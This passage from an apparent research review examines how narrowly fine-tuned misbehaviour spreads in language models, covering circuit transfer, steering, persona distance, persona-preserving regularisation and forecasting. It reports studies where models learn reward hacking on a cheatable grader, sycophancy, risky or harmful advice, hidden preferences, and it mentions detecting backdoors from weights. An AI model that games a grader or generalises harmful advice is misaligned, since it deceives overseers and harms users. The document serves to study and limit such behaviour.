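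Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and the main results lack complete confidence intervals. The method also may not have detected a transferable operation in these heads even if one existed. It did work with a *function vector*, which is the average activation from worked examples of a task. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model perform the task. It raised Qwen's success on comparison problems from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't state the task, but it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

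The transfer test is harder because the target prompt already names an operation, so the method has to override a competing instruction. It did this in a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, but only one of three training runs produced a compact state that the method could move. So the failures in the large models don't prove that no transferable state exists.

A follow-up used two-step problems of the forms $(a \pm b) \times c$ and $(a \pm b) + c$. Quirke added a direction that distinguishes the inner plus from the inner minus to Qwen's activations. In the multiplication form, the model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials when the edit was from plus to minus, and in 0 of 32 when it was from minus to plus. The addition form also gave 0 of 32. The 95% upper bound for 32 trials is 10.9%. One of the two multiplication edits barely affected the output, so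 its null result is weaker evidence. The same experiment on Llama crashed in the test software before any injection and produced no result, so the two-step finding applies only to Qwen.

None of these models had been fine-tuned for the experiment, and every patch stayed within one model, but the result still affects how to interpret cross-model patching. Cross-model patching normally runs both models on the same prompt, so it resembles Quirke's repair test more than his transfer test. If replacing five heads reduces misalignment on many subjects, those heads matter for those subjects, but they don't necessarily hold a "give good advice" state that would work if copied from one question to another.

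### Many circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether a model uses different mechanisms when a search finds different circuits in different contexts. They kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The model saw a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, then A B C again, and had to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four.

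They searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests connections between components one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models under five word conditions, three times each with fresh data, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average only 36.6% of the connections found in either. But circuits from separate repeats of the search within one band shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference came from the search itself. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

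To test the remaining difference, the researchers started with a core of connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, these additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. The connections that had seemed specific to one band were therefore useful for every band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit, except in the smallest model, where low accuracy made the estimate unstable.

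The researchers used a positive control to check that the method can detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of them, switching off attention heads damaged copying and switching off MLPs damaged the memorised answers, confirming that these models used two routes. The circuits for the two routes overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeats of the same route, and connections specific to one route did not help the other.

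In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the extra connections also transferred well, with 94% to 99% of their benefit carrying over to other bands. One of the five models kept a small advantage of 1.9 percentage points on its own band.

Whole circuits didn't always transfer perfectly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. A circuit can therefore fail in a new context even when the model uses the same mechanism there, because the search removed connections that had little effect on the original prompts.

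Accuracy also depends on whether the intervention works on whole components or individual connections. It rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, instead of only the connections ACDC had selected. Replacing a head's entire output, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, is a coarser intervention that can show that a head matters without showing which of its connections matter.

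### Moving a state and reusing a circuit

The two studies transfer different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether explanations transfer. Quirke copies an activation from one prompt to another that asks for a different operation. Bayat Makou and colleagues keep the task the same and reuse a list of connections on new words, and the model computes new activations along those connections. The same heads could easily handle both addition and subtraction even though the activation from an addition problem is useless in a subtraction problem.

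Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched activations from one prompt into another from a different band. In all but the smallest model, the patched model gave the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This isn't evidence against Quirke either, because both prompts required copying. The patch worked best in late layers, at the position where the model makes its prediction, and by then the activation may already contain the answer. So the experiment shows that the model represents answers in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reaches them.

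The two studies support different precautions for explaining a fine-tuned behaviour. Finding different circuits for medical and financial misalignment is not enough to establish two mechanisms. For example, the heads that differed between Haseeb and Tahir's three sets may reflect noise in the search. Repeating the search on fresh prompts for the same model would show how much variation to expect. Finding the same circuit in the medical and financial models would not show that its activations carry the same content in both.

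### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures consistency across contexts without first choosing which connections belong to the circuit. For each connection $e$ and each type of problem $s$, he calculates the average change in a performance measure $L$ when he disrupts that connection:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right].$$

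$M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with connection $e$ disrupted. The full list of connection scores is a *soft circuit*. To compare two types of problem, Sun ranks the connections by score for each type and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is *circuit stable* if the average correlation exceeds a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

He applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 types of problem defined by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the types formed roughly five groups. Problems whose first number was longer fell into a different group from those whose second number was longer, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, and swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed it by more than 20%.

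Sun interprets the unstable circuits as a sign that the model has not learned a single general procedure for addition. That may be right, but the copying experiments suggest comparing the correlation between two types of problem with the correlation between two fresh samples of the same type, because sampling noise may also make two soft circuits differ. Low accuracy could also make the scores noisier, in which case poor performance would lower the correlation, rather than unstable circuits causing poor performance.

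The measure would also suit studies of how a fine-tuned behaviour spreads, with contexts in place of digit lengths. If the same components ranked highly for bad advice about medicine, money and marriage, a circuit found in one context would be more likely to work in the others. Sun's experiments did not involve behaviours added by fine-tuning, and a high correlation would not show that the components do the same thing in each context.

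### Two circuits with the same outputs

Rival explanations can fit every answer and still make different predictions. Suppose a fine-tuned model has two components, $P$ and $Q$, and gives bad advice when $P + 0.2Q$ is greater than 0.6. Half the questions used in the search are about money, and both components output 1 on them. Both output 0 on the other half, so the model gives bad advice only about money.

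One researcher proposes $P$ as the circuit and another proposes $Q$. Each tests the proposal by holding the other component at its average value, 0.5. With only $P$ active, the total is 1.1 for money questions and 0.1 for the rest. With only $Q$ active, it is 0.7 and 0.5. Both one-component circuits reproduce all the answers, but they come apart when someone changes a component during a money question:

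| Change | Full model | $P$ circuit | $Q$ circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, bad advice | 1.1, bad advice | 0.7, bad advice |
| Set $P$ to 0 | 0.2, good advice | 0.1, good advice | 0.7, bad advice |
| Set $Q$ to 0 | 1.0, bad advice | 1.1, bad advice | 0.5, good advice |

Both results match the $P$ circuit's predictions and not the $Q$ circuit's. A new context could also distinguish the two circuits. For example, if a question about marriage activates $Q$ but not $P$, the full model gives good advice, while the $Q$ circuit wrongly predicts that the bad advice has spread.

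The size of the change matters too. If the researcher sets either component to 100, the full model and both circuits give bad advice, so the test can't distinguish between the two circuits. A useful intervention keeps each component within its normal range.

### States the model would not normally reach

An intervention can take a model outside the range of activations that prompts produce, either by making an activation far larger than any prompt would or by combining activations of normal size that never occur together. The first problem is more likely with steering. The second is more likely with cross-model patching, because the patched model runs on a mixture of two models' activations that neither would produce alone.

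In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the natural change in activations it might be expected to imitate. They gave a Qwen model ten examples of changing present-tense verbs to past tense, and a Llama model ten examples of English-to-Spanish translation. For each prompt, they also made a shuffled version that paired the inputs with the wrong outputs. The difference in a model's activations between the two versions shows how much they naturally change when the examples demonstrate the task.

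The researchers then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompts by editing the last token of the prompt. As a reference, they copied in the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows what share of the reference edit's gain was recovered, measured by the margin between the right answer and an alternative.

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
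|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add a function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the same vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked only at this size, and copying the natural activation at the same place had almost no effect. So the vector changed the answer without recreating the state the model reaches when it follows the examples.

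In Qwen, the effect wasn't specific to the right vector. Three other vectors of equal length, built from related activations or another task, had effects of 61% to 67%, and a random vector had an effect of 18%. In Llama, none of the comparison vectors had an effect above 9%.

In the same study, one edit did change the value the model used in later computation. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written text alone. The model then applied the next move to the flipped value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. If they changed the next move, the result changed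 to match. This is much better evidence than a changed answer alone, because it shows that the model used the new value correctly in later computation.

The researchers compared the models on one task and edited only the last token, at one layer per model that they chose because steering worked well there. The natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers, which would explain why copying one activation failed. The result therefore doesn't show that all steering is unnatural.

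A simple check for the steering experiments on emergent misalignment is to compare the size of the steering vector with the size of the change fine-tuning made. The difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, on the same prompt and at the same layer and token, measures that change. If a persona direction causes misalignment only at many times that size, steering with it may make the model misbehave in a different way than fine-tuning did.

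### Narrow test models and ordinary post-training

A circuit may pass all these tests and still describe an unusual kind of model. Researchers often study models fine-tuned on small, uniform datasets in which every example is, say, bad medical advice, whereas ordinary post-training combines many tasks.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of pretraining text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To translate the average difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model output a related token. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

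For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead. They tested 33 narrowly trained models in all, including some trained on false facts about baking and one trained to prefer cats. When GPT-5 had these results and could ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. It was less successful at identifying specific details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

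Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking regardless of the text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace's direction with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, as overfitting would imply. They got slightly worse for Gemma, but replacing activations along unrelated directions also made them worse, so that result is hard to interpret.

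Mixing other data into the training set weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text to 40,000 fine-tuning samples reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify more than the broad topic. However, mixing sometimes made the models learn the intended false facts less well, most noticeably Llama-3.2-1B. Training on a moderately broad domain also left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace.

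Narrow test models are therefore a poor guide to how easily a tool will work on a normally trained model. A method may find the fine-tuned behaviour in them because a signal of the training topic is active in almost every context. This signal might also contribute to the spread, since it is present even in contexts unrelated to the training data. That would fit the findings that prefix tokens can carry misalignment to new subjects and that mixing in good answers from other subjects reduces the spread. But the link is untested, because Minder and colleagues measured how removing the signal affected text prediction, not misalignment.

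A direct test would be to fine-tune two models on the same bad advice, mixing enough ordinary text into the second model's training data to weaken the trace but not enough to remove the spread. If a circuit found in the first model also repaired the second in several contexts, and did so better than matched random sets, it would be less likely to be a product of overfitting.

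## Predicting where a behaviour will spread

A circuit that passes every test in new contexts explains spread that researchers have already observed, but it may not let them predict where the behaviour will appear next. For example, five attention heads might carry misalignment wherever it appears, yet a researcher who knew this could still be unable to say whether it will appear in an untested context.

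Once a model has been fine-tuned, researchers can study its internals to predict its behaviour in a new context without sampling answers there. They can also make a prediction before fine-tuning, using only the original model and the training data. This earlier prediction is harder because they must also predict the outcome of the training, but it is more valuable because they can use it to avoid a bad training run.

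### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues built their grids of training and test prompts to test the Persona Hierarchy Model, a theory of how fine-tuned behaviours spread. According to the theory, a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, which also influences its answers under every other prompt. Prompts that ask the model to be an angel or a merchant evoke local personas, which matter mainly in their own contexts. If the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default persona and the behaviour spreads, but if it evokes a distant one, fine-tuning mostly changes that local persona and the behaviour stays in its context.

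To measure closeness, the researchers ran the original model on 10,000 samples of web text under each system prompt $s$ and averaged the hidden state at the last input token. This gives a vector $\mu_\ell(s)$ for each layer $\ell$. The persona distance is the average cosine distance from the vector for the default prompt $s_0$, which has no added system message:

$$d(s, s_0) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\right].$$

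$L$ is a band of middle layers, 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The calculation needs only the original model, although the researchers chose the layers partly by patching models they had already fine-tuned.

The 120 models in the grids covered goblin mentions, sycophancy about arithmetic, reward hacking and short reasoning. The researchers correlated the distances with the narrowness scores separately for each behaviour. The four correlations averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less.

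A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variance in narrowness, and one of 0.59 for about a third. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, which suggests that a few extreme prompts contribute much of the trend. With only 15 training prompts per grid, a single correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.90. Averaging over four behaviours narrows this interval less than it might seem, because the researchers list only 16 system prompts in all, so the behaviours must share nearly all of them. A prompt that is unusual in some way unrelated to personas would therefore affect all four correlations.

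The distance also depends only on the training prompt, so there is one number for each row of the grid. It can indicate that a model trained as an angel will spread its behaviour less than one trained as a secretary, but not whether the behaviour will reach the merchant prompt. The distance between the training prompt and each test prompt might predict individual cells, but Zhao and colleagues don't report trying this, or comparing persona distance with a simpler measure such as similarity of wording. They describe persona distance as a predictor of relative narrowness, not a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread.

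### Moving a prompt closer to the default

To test whether the distance matters causally, Zhao and colleagues tried to change it. In one experiment, they trained a model on one behaviour with no system prompt, then on a second behaviour under a distinctive prompt. In every pairing, the second behaviour spread more widely than it did without the earlier training. Training on goblin mentions first, for example, cut the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 and moved the later training prompts closer to the default.

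The largest drops in narrowness came from training the same behaviour twice, and they exaggerate how much the first stage changed the spread of the second. Narrowness for goblin mentions fell by about 59 points, from 63.5 to 4.8, but after the first stage the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its answers under other prompts. The second stage raised this rate by about 22 percentage points, to 68.0%. The same training on a fresh model produced a rate of only 0.4%, so the earlier training did change how the later training spread, but by about 22 points rather than 59.

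In a more direct experiment, they trained the model to answer under one prompt as it would under another, using 8,000 samples of web text, and only then taught it the behaviour. When the target was the default prompt, narrowness fell in all nine cases they tried. For the nerdy "playful mentor" prompt, they also tried other targets:

| Earlier training | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
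|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac (control) | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default gave the smallest distance and the lowest narrowness for all three behaviours, as the theory predicts, but the size of the effect was much less consistent. Cutting the distance by 94% removed all the narrowness of reward hacking but only 17% of the narrowness of goblin mentions. In the control row, where the mentor prompt's distance barely changed, the narrowness of sycophancy still fell by 9 points and that of reward hacking rose by 7.5. Several other changes in the table are no bigger than these.

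Imitation training changes the distance, but it also teaches the model to ignore the mentor prompt. Later training under that prompt would therefore probably affect the model's behaviour without the prompt, even if the default persona has no special role. Breaking down the rows for other targets by test prompt could help distinguish these explanations. When the mentor imitates the angel, the behaviour should spread widely if the default has a special role, but mainly to the angel if the model simply confuses the two prompts.

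### Protecting the default persona

If changes to the default persona cause spread, preventing those changes should limit it. *Persona-preserving regularisation* (PPR) adds a penalty for departing from the original model's answers under the default prompt, while the task examples all use the training prompt:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right].$$

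Here $f_\theta$ is the model in training and $x$ is a query. Zhao and colleagues applied this to models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which behaviours normally spread widely. Each cell gives the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt, then its average rate under other prompts.

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary fine-tuning | With PPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% |
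| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% |

PPR also worked on the Llama models trained on risky financial advice with an arbitrary line as the system prompt. Misalignment without that line fell from 28–49% to 2.1–4.6%, while the rates with it stayed about the same on average.

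For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a version of the penalty calculated on answers the model itself writes during training. They tested it on the coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat, and averaged the results over three training runs. Accuracy in the table is the mean over four test prompts.

| Training method | Reward hacking under the four prompts | Mean accuracy |
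|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 44.0% |
| Standard KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| Training prompt that asks for the exploit | 23.3–45.1% | 39.1% |
| PPR | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

PPR reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. The standard penalty, which keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt, also eliminated reward hacking but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy on 150 problems was about four points higher with PPR than with that penalty.

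This result is good for training but provides little evidence about the theory. If PPR had confined the persona to the training prompt, reward hacking should have continued under that prompt, but PPR removed it there as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare that reinforcement learning seldom rewarded it, in which case PPR would have prevented the behaviour rather than confined it.

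The supervised results are better evidence. The penalty covered only the default prompt, yet goblins also became rare under other prompts, such as one for a noir detective. A shared persona would explain this, but so would a more general effect, in which holding the model steady under any second prompt teaches it to tie the behaviour to the first. Comparing the spread when the penalty is applied under the angel prompt instead would distinguish these explanations. Protecting the default clearly helps limit spread, but the evidence that a single shared persona causes the spread is suggestive so far.

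### Predicting scores question by question

Even under one prompt, a misaligned model answers some questions much more harmfully than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this variation from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. A judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for harmlessness, on 1,414 ordinary user questions or 320 questions about harmful subjects.

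For each question $i$, they took the original model's activation $a_i$, measured it along 150 random directions $d_j$, and squared the results:

$$x_{ij} = (a_i^\top d_j)^2.$$

The researchers used these 150 numbers to predict each question's average score with a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero. In cross-validation, they fitted the regression to some of the questions and tested it on the rest. It explained 22% to 52% of the variance, depending on the model, the data and how the researchers summarised the prompt's activations. Its typical error was 16–21 points, compared with 24–26.5 points for always guessing the average. The researchers also shuffled the scores 200 times, and no shuffled version did as well. Activations from the purely pretrained version of each model worked about equally well, explaining 27% to 48% of the variance.

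The regression uses activations from before fine-tuning, but it was fitted to scores measured afterwards. So it forecasts scores on untested questions for a model that has already been fine-tuned and tested on many similar ones. Each experiment also drew all its questions from one pool. Fitting the regression on ordinary questions and predicting scores on the harmful ones would be closer to forecasting behaviour in a new context.

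Shuffling rules out chance, but the prediction could still depend only on the subject of each question. Any damaged model may give more harmful answers to questions about weapons than to questions about recipes, and activations certainly encode a question's subject. A regression on the text of the questions would show whether the model's internals improve the prediction, but this comparison is missing.

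A separate analysis asked whether test questions resemble the training prompts inside the original model. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 main directions along which the model's activations vary across the training prompts. If $P$ projects onto those directions and $\mu$ is the average training activation, a test question's overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert P(a_i - \mu) \rVert}{\lVert a_i - \mu \rVert}.$$

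After fine-tuning, they measured how activations had changed on the training prompts and the test questions. The main directions of change on the training prompts reconstructed the change on the test questions well, with average cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token. Test questions that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning changed in ways more similar to them. At layer 32, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when they measured overlap with random directions. At layer 64, the final layer, it explained 26%, compared with 4%.

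Overlap can be computed from only the original model and the training prompts, so it comes closer to a forecast before training. But it predicts how activations will move, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that questions with more overlap get more harmful answers. They also tested only LoRA and one model family for both analyses, and looked at one layer at a time.

### Why broad misalignment may be easier to learn

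Experts surveyed before the first results on emergent misalignment came out failed to predict it. This is only one missed forecast, but it shows that broad misalignment was not the obvious outcome. One later explanation is that training tends to produce broad misalignment because it is a more stable and efficient solution than bad behaviour confined to one subject.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They also trained a narrow version with a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on parallel questions outside medicine. This version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

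They compared the two solutions in three forms: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each at layer 24 of 48. *Efficiency* means reaching a low training loss with a small change to the model. When they scaled each solution up and down, the broad one always reached a lower loss, and usually did so with a smaller change. For *stability*, they mixed noise $y$, at right angles to the trained parameters $x$, into those parameters:

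$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y.$$

At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the narrow solution's loss rose more. A narrow model became broadly misaligned when its training continued without the penalty.

One possible reason is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and the training loss rises steeply when it makes a confident mistake. Suppose a broad model gives the training answer a probability of 0.90 on every question, while a narrow model gives it 0.99 on the 95% of questions it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.94, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.11. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it directly.

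The difference in loss is partly expected, because the penalty gives the narrow model a second objective, which tends to raise its loss on the first. The experiment in which they removed the penalty is more convincing, since only the medical data drove training from then on. Zhang and colleagues add some support with a different experiment, in which they trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a less misaligned solution. On sets of at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about four points better than another run with an equal or higher training loss.

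Models don't always learn the broad solution. Goblin mentions trained under the nerdy prompt mostly stayed within that prompt without any penalty. This could be consistent with the hypothesis, because a fixed system prompt is easier to recognise than a medical question. But the random code string was just as easy to recognise, and misalignment still spread beyond it. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. It is still unclear why models would represent misalignment as one easily reached thing, and Domingues and colleagues call the reason for such broad generalisation contested.

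The argument is hard to use for forecasting because comparing the two solutions requires training both. Once the broad model has been trained, it is quicker to test where the behaviour spreads by asking that model questions.

### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts made before training, using more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a dataset and a kind of failure, such as deception. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will increase that failure significantly, and by more than harmless training does. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The final test used the five most capable models with datasets that the forecaster had not learned from.

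Leading language models forecast poorly when simply asked to. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a case where the failure increased above one where it didn't, ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and guessing would give 0.5. A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.801. It uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A small regression then combines the ratings with the failure's usual frequency and the target model's rate of that failure before training. The regression relied almost entirely on one number, the dataset's strongest push towards any failure at all.

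The forecasts are useful but far from precise. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting the 22% rate at which failures emerged in the test. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions and datasets of about 1,000 examples, and each forecast covered only whether a failure would increase, not by how much or under which system prompts. The method needs no access to the target's weights or activations, so interpretability tools that use them ought to forecast better.

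In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used activations for the same purpose. They averaged the original model's final-token activations over the training data, then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. Some datasets carried a hidden preference, such as for pandas or Ronald Reagan, although the examples seemed unrelated to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

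| Preference | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, one was far too low and one was in the wrong direction. Even the close ones overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried multiples from 0 to 8 and took the best result as their prediction. In a real forecast, they would have to choose the multiple before knowing the outcome.

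### A proposed forecasting test

The following protocol is a proposal, not an established method. It would test whether a circuit or a weight-space probe can predict where a behaviour will spread in an already fine-tuned model.

1. Freeze the tool. Fix the components or weight directions, and a formula that turns their activity on a prompt into a predicted rate of the behaviour. Fit the formula only on contexts where the rate is already known. A weight-space probe has to take the new prompt as input, because the effect of a weight update depends on it, but the model doesn't have to write an answer.
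2. Name the unseen contexts before testing them. They should include new subjects under the training prompt, familiar subjects under new prompts, and some contexts where the forecast is that nothing will happen. Without the last group, a tool that always predicts spread could score well.
3. State the expected size of the change for each context, with a range, such as a rise of 30 percentage points, give or take 10. For a circuit, also state how much of that rise replacing its activations will remove. Failed transfers between prompts are a warning that the same heads may not do the same job everywhere.
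4. Make rival forecasts by cheaper means. One should use the similarity between the new prompt and the training prompt, and another a small behavioural sample of perhaps 20 answers from the new context.
5. Collect a large sample of answers in every context and compare the errors. Repeat this for several fine-tuned models, since contexts tested on one model share its peculiarities.

A small sample of answers will be hard to beat as a way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If the true rate is 30%, 20 answers to different questions estimate it with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a less accurate tool adds little wherever sampling is possible. Internal tools can add more when a behaviour is rare or has a hidden trigger. For example, 20 answers would miss a behaviour with a rate of 1% about 82% of the time.

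No published study appears to have done all this with either a full circuit or a weight-space probe, though one could easily exist in such a new field. Haseeb and Tahir ran the nearest circuit experiment, testing their five-head sets on prompts left out of the search. They also replaced the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, and this hardly changed that model's preferences between safe and harmful answers. But they didn't predict how far misalignment would fall, or which prompts would produce it.

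*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the closest attempt to predict a behaviour's spread from weights. Paul trained a classifier on the singular values and directions of LoRA updates to Llama-3.2-3B. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often 24 adapted models complied with harmful requests, above the minimum of 0.60 that Paul had set in advance. The scores rank models on one benchmark but don't predict how often a model will comply in a particular context. The classifier also failed on adapters built by a different method, and rated all of them healthier than any harmful adapter of the kind it was trained on.

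In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the raw weights of other networks. The model detected kinds of backdoor that were absent from its training, but the networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and the model didn't predict which inputs would trigger a backdoor. Paul's experiment would be easier to extend. Testing each adapter in several unseen contexts, with a predicted rate for each context, would cover most of the proposal.
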